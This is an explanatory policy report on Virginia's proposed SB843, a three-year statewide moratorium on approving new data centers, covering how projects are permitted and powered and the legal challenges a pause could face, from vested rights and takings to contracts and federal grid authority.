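# Virginia's SB843: the proposed three-year statewide moratorium on new data centers

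## How Virginia approves and powers data centers

Senate Bill 843 (SB843) would bar Virginia's local governments and state agencies from approving new data centers from July 1, 2027 to July 1, 2030. The pause is meant to give the state time to plan for the effects on the power grid, transmission lines and electricity customers, according to Potomac Local News' *Perry proposes statewide data center moratorium bill* (2026). State Senator Russet Perry, a Democrat from Loudoun County, filed the bill in October 2026 with Senator Danica Roem of Prince William County. The General Assembly, the state legislature, will consider it in the session that opens in January 2027.

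A moratorium of this kind works by withholding approvals, so its effect would depend on which approvals a data center needs, who grants them, and whether those people could already refuse.

A data center is a building full of computers that store and process data for websites, email, banks, video services and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. The computers and their cooling equipment run day and night. A small data center needs 5 to 20 megawatts (MW) of power and a large one needs 100 MW or more, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), the legislature's own research body. A Virginia town of 10,000 people uses about 10 MW.

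### How many there are, and why they are in Loudoun

Counts of Virginia's data centers differ mostly because people count different things. In late 2024 JLARC counted about 340 buildings on about 150 sites, where a site could be one small building or a campus of seven. A Virginia Mercury photo caption from October 2026, which ran in both Williamsburg Yorktown Daily's *Virginia lawmakers propose moratoriums on new data centers* (2026) and The Alexandria Brief's *Data center moratorium bills stack up ahead of Virginia legislative session in January* (2026), gives a figure of over 680. That figure includes planned facilities as well as operating ones, so the two numbers don't show that the industry doubled in two years. GMU CARE's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2026), a George Mason University policy brief, warns that sources variously count buildings, campuses and "facilities", and that any count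 of a fast-growing industry is a snapshot.

Electricity use is a more consistent measure of size. JLARC estimated that the state's data centers used about 5,050 MW, roughly what 2 million Virginia households need.

About half of Virginia's data center industry is in Loudoun County, west of Washington, whether measured by sites, floor space or energy use. Loudoun, Prince William and Fairfax counties together have 80 percent of the industry, and the rest is spread over 11 other localities, with clusters around Richmond and in Mecklenburg County on the southern border. The densest part, in eastern Loudoun north of Dulles International Airport, is known as "Data Center Alley." Northern Virginia is the largest data center market in the world, with more than twice the capacity of the second largest, Beijing.

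The cluster grew from the region's closeness to the federal government. Data-processing companies and government laboratories settled near their federal customers in the mid-twentieth century. In the 1990s an internet exchange point, where separate networks pass traffic to one another, drew telecommunications firms and early internet companies. Fiber-optic cable, cheap and reliable power, and open land attracted more companies.

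After that, the cluster attracted more data centers, because computers that sit close together exchange data faster. For example, at the Ashburn campus of Equinix, a company that rents out data center space, a customer in any of the nine buildings could connect directly to a customer in any other, according to Virginia Places' *Data Centers in Virginia*. The state added a sales tax exemption for data center equipment in 2010. More recently, as land in Northern Virginia has become scarce and local rules tighter, developers have moved south along Interstate 95. JLARC found that by September 2024, seven localities without data centers had recently approved campuses or had applications pending.

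### Zoning and the site plan

A developer first looks for a large, flat piece of land near power lines and fiber. The next step after the purchase depends on the local zoning ordinance, which divides a county into zones and lists the uses each zone permits.

If the ordinance lists data centers as a by-right use in that zone, the developer does not need a vote by elected officials. The county can enforce only the rules already in the ordinance, such as a maximum height or a minimum distance from the property line, so it cannot require a wider buffer even if the neighbors object.

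In other zones, the ordinance may allow data centers only with a special permit, which some counties call a special exception or a special use permit. The elected board of supervisors decides whether to grant it, often after a public hearing. If the zone does not allow data centers at all, the developer has to ask the board to rezone the land. Both decisions are discretionary, meaning that the board may refuse, which also gives it room to bargain. For example, it can approve a project on condition that the buildings are lower or farther from nearby houses.

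By-right approval spread partly by accident, because local ordinances kept their old classifications as data centers grew. Ten or fifteen years ago, a data center was often no bigger than an office building, and local ordinances treated it as one. Loudoun originally classed data centers as an office use, and Fairfax classed them as telecommunications facilities until 2021, which allowed them in some residential and office zones. In March 2025, Loudoun's supervisors voted 7 to 2 to end by-right approval and require a special exception, though GMU CARE notes that applications filed before February 12 of that year remain under the old rules.

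Every project, by-right or not, then needs an approved site plan, a detailed drawing of buildings, roads, drainage and utilities that local staff check against existing rules. Staff may reject a plan that breaks a rule, but they must say what is wrong with it, and the county has to approve the plan once the developer has corrected the fault. The site plan is therefore the main local approval for a by-right data center, and nobody with discretion ever rules on the project. *State senator calls for data center moratorium in Virginia* (Scott, 2026) lists site plans among the local approvals SB843 would bar, along with rezonings and special-use permits. Including site plans matters because a moratorium on rezonings and special-use permits alone would still let by-right projects go through the county's process.

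### The Dillon Rule

These limits on Virginia's counties and cities come from the Dillon Rule, which the state's courts follow and which is named for John Dillon, a nineteenth-century Iowa judge. The rule gives a local government only the powers that the state legislature has expressly granted, those that necessarily follow from an express grant, and those it could not function without. If there is reasonable doubt whether a local government has a power, a court will hold that it does not.

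The Dillon Rule affects how localities regulate data centers. JLARC found that some localities were unsure whether they could require a developer to model a building's noise before construction, or whether they could set noise limits for data centers in their zoning ordinances. It proposed that the General Assembly "expressly authorize" both. Prince William County (2026), in a summary of that year's bills, lists HB1112, which was meant to let local governments consider the strain on the electric grid when they design their zoning. A county in a state without the Dillon Rule might have been able to do this without a state bill.

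Legislators have expanded local review in some respects. SB94 became law in 2026, according to *Bill of the Day* from Virginia Conservation Network, an advocacy group that favors tighter rules. The law adds noise and site assessments to the local process, along with disclosure of the new power lines and substations a project will need. But the legislature can also suspend the power it grants to localities to approve data centers, and SB843 relies on that authority.

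### The air permit

Nearly all data centers in Virginia keep diesel generators on site for power failures because they promise their customers uninterrupted service. The average site has permits for 54 generators, and the state total is about 8,000. Diesel exhaust contains nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. A new development that could emit more than 40 tons of nitrogen oxides a year needs an air permit from the Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ), the state agency that enforces federal and state pollution rules. Data centers' potential emissions usually exceed that threshold.

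DEQ may refuse a permit if the generators would break air-quality rules, but more typically it limits their use through permit conditions. Generators at nearly all existing sites may run only in emergencies and for maintenance. Each site also has a yearly emissions cap, which a campus running all its generators at once would probably reach within days. JLARC calculated that in 2023 the industry emitted 7 percent of what its permits allowed.

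DEQ also regulates large water withdrawals, but most data centers buy water from a local utility that holds the permit. Only two had their own withdrawal permits when JLARC checked. DEQ does not decide in either role whether a county has too many data centers or whether the grid can power another one.

### The request for power

Meanwhile, the developer has to ask an electric utility for service. For a large project, the power request is often the slowest step. A data center takes 12 to 18 months to build, while a major new transmission line often takes five to seven years.

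Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, serves much of Northern Virginia. It owns power plants, the high-voltage transmission lines that carry electricity over long distances, and the lower-voltage distribution lines that deliver it to homes and businesses. Thirteen smaller, customer-owned cooperatives deliver power in other areas, and JLARC expected about 60 percent of future data center growth to occur in their territories.

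A Virginia utility must by law serve any customer in its territory, whether the customer wants 10 kilowatts or 300 megawatts, but it can make the customer wait. The owner of the transmission system, usually Dominion, studies how the new load would affect the lines. If the study shows overloaded equipment or unsafe voltages, the utility cannot connect the data center until the upgrades are built. For this reason, Dominion stopped connecting new data centers in Loudoun for three months in 2022. In July 2024 it told customers that large new connections anywhere in its transmission zone would take one to three years longer than before.

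When JLARC wrote, it was less clear whether a utility could also delay service because there were too few power plants, rather than too few lines. Representatives of one cooperative thought it could not. JLARC advised the legislature to give utilities authority to "delay, but not deny" service in either case. Even with that change, utilities would still have had a duty to serve data centers eventually.

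### Substations, transmission lines and the State Corporation Commission

Large data centers draw too much power for ordinary street-level lines, so each usually connects to the transmission system through its own substation, a fenced yard of equipment that lowers the voltage. Some also need a new transmission line. Different governments control substations and transmission lines.

A substation, like a data center, falls under local zoning. The ordinance may allow it by right or may require a special permit, which the board of supervisors can refuse. State law also requires a local review of whether the substation fits the county's long-term plan.

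The State Corporation Commission (SCC), whose members the General Assembly elects, decides whether most transmission lines can be built. The utility applies for a certificate of public convenience and necessity, and the case runs much like a trial, with evidence, expert witnesses and cross-examination. The SCC may refuse the application. To approve it, the SCC must find that the line is needed, that existing corridors cannot meet the need, that the route avoids or minimizes harm to scenery, historic places, the environment and health, and that the line will not materially harm reliability or rates. A county can testify or join the case as a party, and can ask the SCC to weigh the cost of burying the line. But it cannot veto the line, because a line the SCC has approved legally counts as complying with local plans and ordinances.

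Some data centers don't require such a case, because they connect to lines with spare capacity or need only upgrades that don't require a certificate, such as restringing existing towers with wire that carries more current. When there is a case, the commissioners rule only on the line and its route, not on the data center, which may already have zoning approval. Because the utility must serve the data center, the data center's demand is part of the argument that the line is necessary.

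The SCC also approves most large power plants, though DEQ can clear smaller renewable ones through a simpler process. The SCC sets utility rates, and in November 2025 it approved a separate rate class for Dominion's customers of 25 MW or more, with 14-year contracts. It also reviews Dominion's long-range plans for meeting demand. It did not approve the 2023 plan, after SCC staff objected that the plan failed to comply with the state's clean-energy law.

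### PJM, and the decision nobody makes

PJM, a not-for-profit organization, runs the grid and the wholesale electricity market for Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states. Every year, PJM and the companies that own transmission lines work out where growing demand will overload the system. PJM then solicits or proposes lines and substations to prevent the overloads. PJM may therefore identify the need for a large new line in Virginia before Dominion proposes it and the SCC reviews it.

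PJM has much less control over power plants. It requires utilities to secure enough generating capacity for the next three years of expected demand, plus a reserve for the hottest and coldest days. But it cannot order anyone to build a plant. It also cannot stop an owner from closing one, although it can pay to keep the plant open for a while. Virginia cannot change these arrangements, because PJM answers to federal regulators.

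A county considers land, DEQ considers pollution, the utility considers when it can connect the customer, the SCC considers a particular line or plant, and PJM considers the reliability of the regional grid. No one is responsible for deciding whether Virginia should supply power to another data center. Some of the people JLARC interviewed wanted the state to start making that decision, and JLARC thought that in theory the SCC could evaluate large requests for power and deny some of them. It cautioned that this would depart from the way American utilities have always worked and could be challenged in court. HB155, a bill in the 2026 session, proposed a version of this idea by moving the approval of data centers with very high power demand from localities to the SCC.

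## What SB843 would prohibit

For three years, SB843 would bar the local boards, local staff and state agencies that now approve parts of a data center project from approving any part, and it would not give the decision to anyone else.

News outlets paraphrase the bill differently on points that affect what the ban would cover, and only the bill's text can settle those points.

### Filing, patrons and dates

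Perry released the draft on October 13, 2026, according to Potomac Local News. By October 15 Perry had filed it for the coming session, as Thompson (2026) reported in *State Senator Files Legislation for Three-Year Moratorium on New Data Centers*. Roem is the other patron, Virginia's term for a bill's sponsor.

The ban would begin on July 1, 2027, as new Virginia laws usually take effect on July 1, and would expire on July 1, 2030 without a further vote. The General Assembly would have to pass another law to lengthen or shorten it. Local governments and agencies could keep approving data centers until the ban began, more than eight months after Perry released the draft.

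### What counts as a data center

Neither Potomac Local News nor Scott gives a definition of "data center" or a minimum size. Both reports are short, so the omission is only weak evidence that the bill has no size threshold.

Virginia law already defines data centers in two ways, by function and by size. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), part of the state budget, applies to facilities whose main service is storing, managing and processing digital data. The General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1515* (2026), an earlier moratorium bill, also borrowed its definition from tax law. Under a definition by function, a 5 MW building that rents out server space would be a data center, but a hospital with a server room would not, because its main service is medical care.

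The Code of Virginia's *Siting of data centers; site assessment* (2026) instead covers a "high energy use facility", meaning one that the applicant reasonably expects to need 100 MW or more from its utility. New York's Senate Bill 9144 would set a lower threshold, stopping permits for data centers capable of using 20 MW or more, according to Troutman (2026), a law firm's review of such bills.

JLARC puts small data centers at 5 to 20 MW. New York's threshold would exempt nearly all of those, and a 100 MW threshold would also exempt many medium-sized ones. If SB843 has no threshold, it would ban new data centers of every size, from the smallest to campuses that draw as much power as a city.

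A threshold would exempt projects that barely affect the grid, but it would also give developers a reason to stay just below it. Fifty buildings of 19 MW each would together need 950 MW, and none would reach New York's limit. A Virginia threshold would therefore need a rule for neighboring buildings with the same owner.

### The local ban

Localities could not approve a data center application that requires a rezoning, special exception, special use permit or site plan, according to Potomac Local News. Scott adds a "plan of development" to the list. Some localities, including Henrico County outside Richmond, use that name for a document that serves the same purpose as a site plan. Naming both would prevent a dispute over whether a county's final review counts as a site plan.

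Under the existing site-assessment law, a locality must require an assessment before it grants a rezoning, special exception or special use permit for a facility of 100 MW or more. A by-right project needs none of these approvals, so it can avoid the assessment regardless of its power use. SB843 would apply more broadly, stopping even by-right projects at the site plan stage.

Williamsburg Yorktown Daily describes the bill differently, as a block on "building permits". A building permit usually comes after the site plan and allows construction to start, so barring these permits could stop a developer who had an approved site plan but had not begun to build. The more detailed lists in the other two reports don't mention building permits, so the newspaper may have used the term loosely for approvals in general.

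Both lists concern approvals, and neither bans accepting applications, holding hearings or refusing projects. Under that wording, a county could review an application during the pause and have it ready for a vote in July 2030. It could also rewrite its zoning ordinance in that time, for example to end by-right approval or require wider buffers.

A county normally has to approve a site plan that meets every existing rule. SB843 would forbid it to do so, but the reports don't explain whether the county should reject the plan or hold it until the ban expires. A developer whose plan was on hold might keep a place in line, while one whose plan was rejected would have to apply again, perhaps under stricter rules.

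The ban would apply statewide, including in counties that want data centers. A board of supervisors in southern Virginia that wanted the tax revenue could not approve a data center campus, even if the local utility had spare power and no residents objected.

### The state ban

HB1515 dealt only with local approvals. Scott reports that SB843 would also bar the SCC, DEQ and any other state agency from approving a data center project.

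Potomac Local News reports that SB843 would bar the state from granting any permit, license, certificate, registration or "other approval". The ban would cover only decisions on developing or siting a data center, its "interconnection" with the grid, its electric distribution service, any "on-site generation" and "related services". Within those subjects, the words "other approval" make the ban very broad, because an agency could not avoid it by giving its decision a different name.

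On-site generation is the most important subject for DEQ because most data centers need an air permit for their diesel generators. By withholding that permit, the state could stop a data center that already had every local approval. The same wording would cover a power plant that a developer wanted to build on its own land to avoid waiting for a grid connection.

The ban's effect on the SCC is harder to judge. The commission rules on transmission lines and power plants, not data centers, so the ban would affect its work only where a line or plant counted as part of a data center project.

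A ban on state approvals would not directly bind Dominion, the electric cooperatives or PJM, because none of them is a state agency. Some data centers can connect to lines with spare capacity without a case before the SCC. Under this wording, Dominion could still connect them during the pause if they had their other approvals.

Williamsburg Yorktown Daily describes a stronger bill, one that would prevent distribution lines, on-site power and related projects from advancing if they "solely serve" data centers. That could mean the utility itself would have to stop work. But the bill would then have to suspend the utility's duty to serve data centers, and neither newspaper mentions that. The narrower reading, a ban on state approvals, fits the more detailed account of the text.

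### High-voltage transmission lines

In a statement about the bill, Perry complained that "massive transmission lines threaten our homes, schools, churches, and farms". These are the tall, high-voltage lines that need a certificate from the SCC. But the state ban, as Potomac Local News describes it, mentions distribution service and interconnection, not transmission.

Some transmission lines might still fall under the ban. "Interconnection" could include a short high-voltage line from the existing grid to a new campus's substation, and the vague phrase "related services" could be read to include one too. *Virginia Democratic Senator Proposes Statewide 3-Year Data Center Moratorium* (Krishnan, 2026) uses a broader phrase, describing a block on permits for "related energy infrastructure".

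The limit on new lines would cover only those that "solely serve" data centers, so most of the larger lines would be exempt. For example, if PJM found that growing demand would overload the grid in Northern Virginia, Dominion might propose a line through several counties to prevent it. Even if data centers were the main reason for the line, it would also carry power for houses, shops and schools, so the SCC could approve it during the pause.

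A line to a group of data centers would be a closer case. If it also supplied even one other customer, such as a warehouse, Dominion could argue that the line no longer solely served data centers and so, on a strict reading, was outside the ban.

The bill, as reported, would probably stop a transmission line built for one new campus but not regional lines. Residents who support SB843 because a regional line would cross their land could see the SCC approve that line anyway. The pause might make some future lines unnecessary by slowing growth in demand, but that would take years.

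It makes sense to leave regional lines out because the bill is meant to give the state time to deal with the strain on the grid, and a major line often takes five to seven years to build. If the SCC also had to stop approving lines, Virginia could reach 2030 with the same overloaded equipment, having lost three years it could have used to fix it. The same reasoning applies to power plants that sell to the whole grid. The reported wording would not cover them because they are neither on a data center's site nor solely for its use.

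### Whether anyone has to write a plan

Potomac Local News gives planning as the reason for the pause, but judging by its report and Scott's, the bill does not require any planning. Both list only prohibitions, and neither mentions an agency that must write the plan, a deadline or any money for the work.

Bills in other states include the requirement. The Vermont Legislature's *S.205* (2026) would direct that state's Public Utility Commission to investigate the construction and operation of AI data centers, recommend how to regulate them, and report to four legislative committees by January 15, 2027. New York's bill would keep its moratorium in place until state agencies had issued new regulations and addressed certain impacts, as Troutman explains.

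Under New York's method, the pause cannot end before the rules exist, but slow agencies could prolong it indefinitely. SB843 would give developers and counties a fixed end date of July 1, 2030, but the ban could expire with no plan in place. Localities could then start approving the accumulated applications.

Virginia could still plan during the pause. The General Assembly meets every January, so legislators could order a study in the 2028, 2029 or 2030 regular session. The SCC would continue to review Dominion's long-range plans, and PJM would continue its yearly study of the grid. However, planners in both processes start from a forecast of demand and work out how to meet it. They don't consider how many data centers Virginia should accept, or where. If that is the plan Perry has in mind, the legislature would have to tell someone to write it. An amendment to SB843 could name an agency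 and set a due date before the ban expires.

### Expansions, replacements and renewals

Krishnan and Thompson both describe a ban on approving new data centers. If the bill is also limited to new data centers, existing ones could keep running. Their operators could also replace worn-out servers, which normally requires none of the approvals in the reported lists.

SB843 might block new buildings on existing data center campuses, because each would need a site plan. An operator could argue that a new building only enlarges an existing data center, while a county could argue that each building is a data center in its own right. Potomac Local News describes the local ban as covering data center applications that require a site plan, and mentions no exemption for existing campuses. This makes the county's reading more likely, though the bill's definition of a data center could change that.

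The state ban could block some upgrades inside existing data centers. An operator that installs more powerful computers may need a larger grid connection or extra generators, and the reported list of subjects the ban covers includes both "interconnection" and "on-site generation." The upgrade could go ahead if the word "new" limits that list to new data centers. Otherwise, the state could not issue the approvals.

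A literal reading would have some odd results for existing data centers. An operator that wanted to replace an old diesel generator with a cleaner one might need a new or amended air permit, which DEQ could not issue until July 2030. Under that reading, the ban would also cover renewals, so it could disrupt an operating data center whose permit expired during the pause.

Nothing in Perry's reported statement suggests the bill is meant to do this. Perry objected to approving more data centers when the state "can't even manage the ones already built", and cleaner generators would presumably help with that. But none of the reported provisions exempts replacements or renewals. A sentence limiting the state ban to new buildings and increases in power demand would remove most of the doubt.

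## Which projects would stop, and the legal limits on a pause

Developers obtain a data center's approvals over several years, so projects would be at very different stages when SB843 took effect on July 1, 2027. The five hypothetical 100 MW projects below show how much would depend on the stage. They are based on the bill's wording as Potomac Local News reported it. SB843 is not yet law and no court has ruled on it, so every statement here about its legal effect is an inference from that wording, existing statutes and earlier cases.

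### No zoning

The developer owns farmland where the county does not allow data centers, and has applied to rezone it. SB843 would stop this project, because the supervisors could not approve the rezoning before July 1, 2030.

The owner would have little to argue in court. Virginia landowners generally have no property interest in a use they only anticipate, or even in their current zoning, according to The Land Lawyers (2022), a law firm's site.

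The moratorium might still delay this developer by less than three years. The reported wording doesn't clearly stop Dominion from studying the request for power during the moratorium. If the project depended on a transmission line due in 2033, an approval in mid-2030 could leave enough time for the site plan and 12 to 18 months of construction. If the nearest line had spare capacity, the project would be delayed by the full three years.

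### Zoning but no site plan

SB843 would also stop a data center project if the supervisors have rezoned the land but county staff have not approved the site plan. The same applies to a by-right project, which never needed a rezoning.

A developer with an approved preliminary plan would be only slightly better off, because the county still could not approve the final plan. The rezoning may already have given the owner a vested right, meaning a legal right to finish the project under the rules in force when the county approved it.

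### A site plan but no air permit

This developer has finished the county's zoning process and needs an air permit from DEQ for its diesel generators. The local ban would no longer affect the project, unless it also covers building permits, as Williamsburg Yorktown Daily reported. The state ban would still stop the project, because DEQ could not issue the permit.

The developer might try to avoid needing the permit, for example by using batteries or fewer and cleaner generators that stay under DEQ's emissions threshold. If the new design needed no state approval, the state could not stop the project by withholding a permit. But the change could require an amended site plan, which the county could not approve if the ban covers amendments.

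New York's Senate Bill 9144 would not revoke permits already issued but would block any further permits for data centers under construction, according to *New York Proposes Moratorium On Data Center Permits*, a summary by the law firm DLA Piper. SB843's reported wording doesn't mention half-finished projects, but it would probably have the same effect on them in Virginia.

### Built but waiting for power

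SB843 could stop a data center project that has a finished building and a generator permit but is waiting for Dominion to connect it, depending on what the connection still requires.

Dominion could probably connect the building during the pause if the nearest line has spare capacity and the substation has its local approvals. A project waiting for a regional line could also connect once that line was finished. But if the building needs its own short high-voltage line, the SCC probably could not approve that line until July 2030. The developer would then still have to wait for the SCC's case and for construction.

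If Williamsburg Yorktown Daily's broader description is right, a completed building could go without grid power for three years even if it needed only a distribution line. Its owner also could not power it with a new gas plant on the property.

On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott halted new data center grid connections until the state's grid operator and utility commission complete an audit, according to *Data Center Legislation* (2026), a white paper from McGuireWoods, a law firm that advises developers. A moratorium on connections stops buildings that are finished but not yet connected. SB843 would stop projects at the zoning stage, when they have barely begun, and could also stop some finished buildings, depending on its exact wording.

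### Operating and seeking to expand

The last project already uses 100 MW and would expand to 150 MW. SB843 would probably block a new building on its campus. It would also block extra generators or a larger grid connection, unless the ban covers only new data centers.

The operator may not need any of these. If its agreement with Dominion already allows 150 MW and the equipment is in place, it could install more computers without asking anyone for approval.

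An owner whose original rezoning covered the whole campus could also argue that the unbuilt part was already approved. A landowner in the city of Suffolk made a similar claim. The city had rezoned land for planned housing in 1988, and its zoning administrator later decided that the owner could develop the remaining, unbuilt part only as an office or commerce park. The trial court found that the 1988 rezoning was an approval, that the owner had relied on it in good faith, and that the owner had spent substantial sums pursuing the project, according to an opinion published by Virginia Courts.

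### What makes a right vested

The rule in the Suffolk dispute comes from the Code of Virginia's *§ 15.2-2307. Vested rights not impaired; nonconforming uses*. A landowner has to meet all three parts of its test:

- The owner has obtained, or benefits from, a "significant affirmative governmental act" that remains in effect and allows a specific project.
- The owner relies on that act in good faith.
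- The owner takes on extensive obligations or substantial expenses in diligent pursuit of the project, in reliance on the act.

The statute lists seven acts that count. Three are common decisions in data center cases, made by elected supervisors or a zoning board: accepting a developer's written conditions as part of a rezoning, approving a rezoning for a specific use or density, and granting a special exception or use permit with conditions. Granting a variance, which excuses an owner from a particular zoning rule, also counts. So does approving a final site plan, or a preliminary one if the developer diligently pursues final approval. The seventh is a zoning official's written decision that a specific use is permissible, once it can no longer be appealed or changed. The list is not exhaustive, so a court could accept other acts.

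Courts have been strict about this first part. In *Board of Supervisors of Prince George County v. McQueen* (McClanahan, 2014), a landowner who wanted to build a cluster subdivision had a "compliance letter" from the county's zoning administrator. The Virginia Supreme Court held that the letter was not a significant governmental act. The court also rejected a vested right in the Greengael case, where a developer had proposed a subdivision but had no such act to rely on, according to a summary that Apgar (2019), a Virginia judge, wrote for William & Mary's law school.

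Under those rulings, a by-right developer with no approved preliminary plan on July 1, 2027 would probably have no vested right, because zoning that already permits data centers is a general rule, not a decision about a specific project. Spending millions of dollars on engineering would probably not change that. A letter confirming the zoning might not help either, unless it was the kind of final written decision that the statute lists. A neighboring landowner whose land the supervisors had rezoned specifically for a data center would easily pass the first part of the test.

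The statute sets no minimum dollar amount for "substantial expenses," but it requires that the owner incur them in reliance on the governmental act, so money spent before the approval should count for little. A developer who bought land in 2024, won a rezoning in 2026 and then ordered transformers would have a stronger claim based on the transformers than on the land.

Good faith could also become an issue because Perry released the bill more than eight months before the ban would begin. A county might argue that a developer who rushed to sign construction contracts in June 2027 was trying to avoid the ban rather than relying on an approval. The developer could answer that the approval was valid and that nobody has to stop work just because the law might change, and the statute doesn't settle which argument would win.

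### Whether a state law can override a vested right

Even a developer who met all three parts of the vesting test might not be protected from SB843. The vesting statute protects a vested right from later amendments to "a zoning ordinance", which is a local law, and SB843 would be a state law. The law firm Hirschler (2019) likewise described vesting as protection from later changes in local land use ordinances.

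A separate statute protects approved site plans, with a similar limit. Under the Code of Virginia's *§ 15.2-2261. Recorded plats or final site plans*, a final site plan is valid for at least five years, and a later change to local rules cannot take away the right to start and complete the project unless the change is "required to comply with state law." The General Assembly wrote both protections and can narrow them or make an exception for data centers.

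The five-year period would still help developers, because a final site plan approved on June 30, 2027 would be valid until at least June 30, 2032, two years after the ban ended. A developer waiting for an air permit would not normally have to start again with the county. A developer with an older plan might need an extension during the pause, and it is unclear whether SB843 would treat an extension as a prohibited approval.

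Developers' best argument rests on the constitution and older case law, because a legislature cannot erase every property right by amending a statute. In *Board of Supervisors of Fairfax County v. Medical Structures* (1972), the Virginia Supreme Court held that "subsequent legislation" could not take away the permitted use from a landowner who had a special use permit, had filed a site plan and had spent substantial sums in good faith. The case concerned a county's zoning change, so it does not decide what the state may do, but it suggests that a court would hesitate to read SB843 as cancelling a project in which the owner already had a vested right.

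The state would reply that a pause cancels nothing, because the owner could resume in 2030 with the same zoning. It would also point out that a vested right to use land for a data center has never included a right to an air permit or a power line. This reply seems strong against a developer who lacks only a DEQ permit. It is weaker against one who has a rezoning but still needs a site plan, because the owner can't use the zoning without it.

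Whether vested projects are exempt could also depend on where legislators place the local ban in the code. Under the vested rights statute, nothing in "this article" authorizes impairing a vested right. Courts would therefore have a reason to exempt vested projects if the ban were in that article, but would largely lose that reason if legislators put it elsewhere or wrote that it applied notwithstanding other law.

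Legislators could avoid much of this litigation by saying which projects are exempt, but an exemption would also weaken the pause because counties have already approved many unbuilt data centers. Maine's governor vetoed a statewide moratorium in April 2026, citing an exemption issue that affected a $550 million redevelopment in the town of Jay, according to McGuireWoods. In August, Pennsylvania's governor removed all data centers from a fast-track permit program, including those the state had already admitted. McGuireWoods concluded that developers can no longer rely on earlier assurances. The firm has an interest in that warning because it sells help with protecting existing approvals, but the Pennsylvania order supports it.

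### A takings claim and *Tahoe-Sierra*

A landowner could also accept that the pause was valid and seek compensation from the state. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires "just compensation" when government takes private property for public use, and courts sometimes apply this requirement to regulations that leave the owner in possession of the land.

The leading case on building moratoriums is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2002. Lake Tahoe, on the California-Nevada border, was losing its clarity because runoff from development fed algae. The regional planning agency used two successive moratoriums, totaling 32 months, to stop nearly all building on the most sensitive land while it wrote a new plan. Landowners argued that by preventing them from building during that time, the agency had automatically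 taken their property and owed them money.

The Court rejected that argument by 6 votes to 3. It held that a temporary ban is not automatically a taking, even if it stops all development, because the land keeps the value of its future use. Courts must instead apply the test from the 1978 case *Penn Central*, weighing the economic harm to the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. The majority also worried that an automatic duty to pay would push planners to rush their decisions.

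The Supreme Court said that any moratorium longer than one year might deserve "special skepticism," but declined to make one year a limit. It relied on the trial court's finding that the agency's 32-month pause was not unreasonable.

SB843's 36-month moratorium would last only four months longer than Tahoe's and would restrict owners much less. The Tahoe owners could build almost nothing, while a Virginia owner could still put up a warehouse or houses if the zoning allowed them. Most owners would lose only the difference in value between data center land and other land for three years. A successful claim seems unlikely for the farmland without zoning.

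However, the Tahoe agency used its moratorium to write a plan, and SB843's reported provisions do not require one. A court skeptical of a long pause would probably ask what the state was doing with the time, so a planning requirement would help defend the law. In July 2026, New York's governor paused state permits for large data centers for up to one year while the state develops standards, McGuireWoods reported.

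The owner of the finished building without power would have the best takings claim, because that owner relied on actual approvals when investing and a data center is hard to use for anything else. Winning would normally get that owner compensation but leave the moratorium in place. If the General Assembly extended the ban in 2030, every owner's claim would become stronger.

### Contract claims

Developers sign contracts with builders, equipment suppliers, future tenants and utilities long before a data center opens. The US Constitution bars states from passing laws "impairing the obligation of contracts," but courts allow some impairments. Under *Sveen v. Melin* (2018), they ask whether the law substantially impairs a contract and, if so, whether it is an appropriate and reasonable way to advance a significant public purpose.

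SB843 would make some of these contracts impossible to perform on time, though it would not change their terms. The parties would look first to their clauses on delays and changes in law. The state would also argue that developers knew they were entering a regulated business. The Supreme Court gave weight to that point in *Energy Reserves Group v. Kansas Power & Light* (1983), when it upheld a Kansas law limiting natural gas prices.

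Claims based on contracts with the state would be harder to dismiss, because courts are more suspicious when a government gets out of its own promises. Companies that receive Virginia's sales tax exemption sign agreements with the state on investment and jobs. If the moratorium prevented a company from meeting its investment target, the company could reasonably ask for more time. Granting an extension would be easier for the state than going to court, and SB843 could include one.

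A moratorium could also stop one of Dominion's largest customers from opening a data center after it had agreed to pay for power over 14 years. The contract would determine whether the customer still owed the money. If the customer did not, Dominion might try to charge other ratepayers for equipment it had already built, which is one of the outcomes SB843's supporters want to prevent.

### The duty to serve

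Section 56-234 of the Virginia Code requires a utility to serve every customer in its territory, with no exception for customers whose demand is inconvenient to meet.

For most projects, SB843 would not conflict with Dominion's duty to serve customers. A data center without zoning or a site plan can't be built, so Dominion would have no building to serve. The bill would conflict with that duty for finished buildings and for operating data centers that want more power. Their owners could demand service in 2028, while the SCC was forbidden to approve the line Dominion needed to provide it.

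The General Assembly created Dominion's duty to serve customers and can suspend it. Courts usually let a later, specific law prevail over an earlier, general one, so Dominion would have a good defense if SB843 made service impossible. But if a connection required no state approval, a ban addressed only to agencies would leave the duty in force, and Dominion would probably have to connect the customer. Legislators could settle the matter by adding a sentence to the bill that suspends the duty for data centers covered by the ban. They could also specify whether customers keep their place in line until 2030.

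In January, the public broadcaster WHRO (2026) reported that PJM's independent market monitor had told PJM to stop connecting new data center loads. The monitor can advise and complain but cannot order PJM to refuse customers, so its advice did not remove a Virginia utility's duty to serve them.

### Federal authority over the grid

Federal law could limit the state ban in ways it would not limit the local one. The Federal Power Act gives the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) authority over interstate transmission and wholesale electricity sales. States keep authority over retail sales, local distribution and power plants, and they generally decide where transmission lines go. A valid federal rule overrides any state law that conflicts with it.

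Connecting a very large customer to the grid falls near the boundary between state and federal authority. States have traditionally treated it as part of retail service, but a 100 MW data center often connects directly to the interstate transmission system. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider federal rules for customers of more than 20 MW that connect this way, and asked for final action by April 30, 2026. All five projects would exceed 20 MW. In December 2025, FERC also ordered PJM to write clearer terms for large customers that locate beside power plants.

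The effect on SB843 depends on the federal terms in force in July 2027. If they only govern how PJM and utilities study a connection and who pays for it, Virginia could probably still refuse to allow construction. If they entitle a qualified customer to connect, a developer could argue that Virginia may not forbid "interconnection" for three years. The state would answer that it was regulating land use and the location of power lines, which Congress has mostly left to the states.

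Texas faces less of this risk because most of its grid is separate from the rest of the country's and outside FERC's control over transmission. Virginia belongs to PJM, so a pause on connections that works in Texas might not survive a legal challenge in Virginia.

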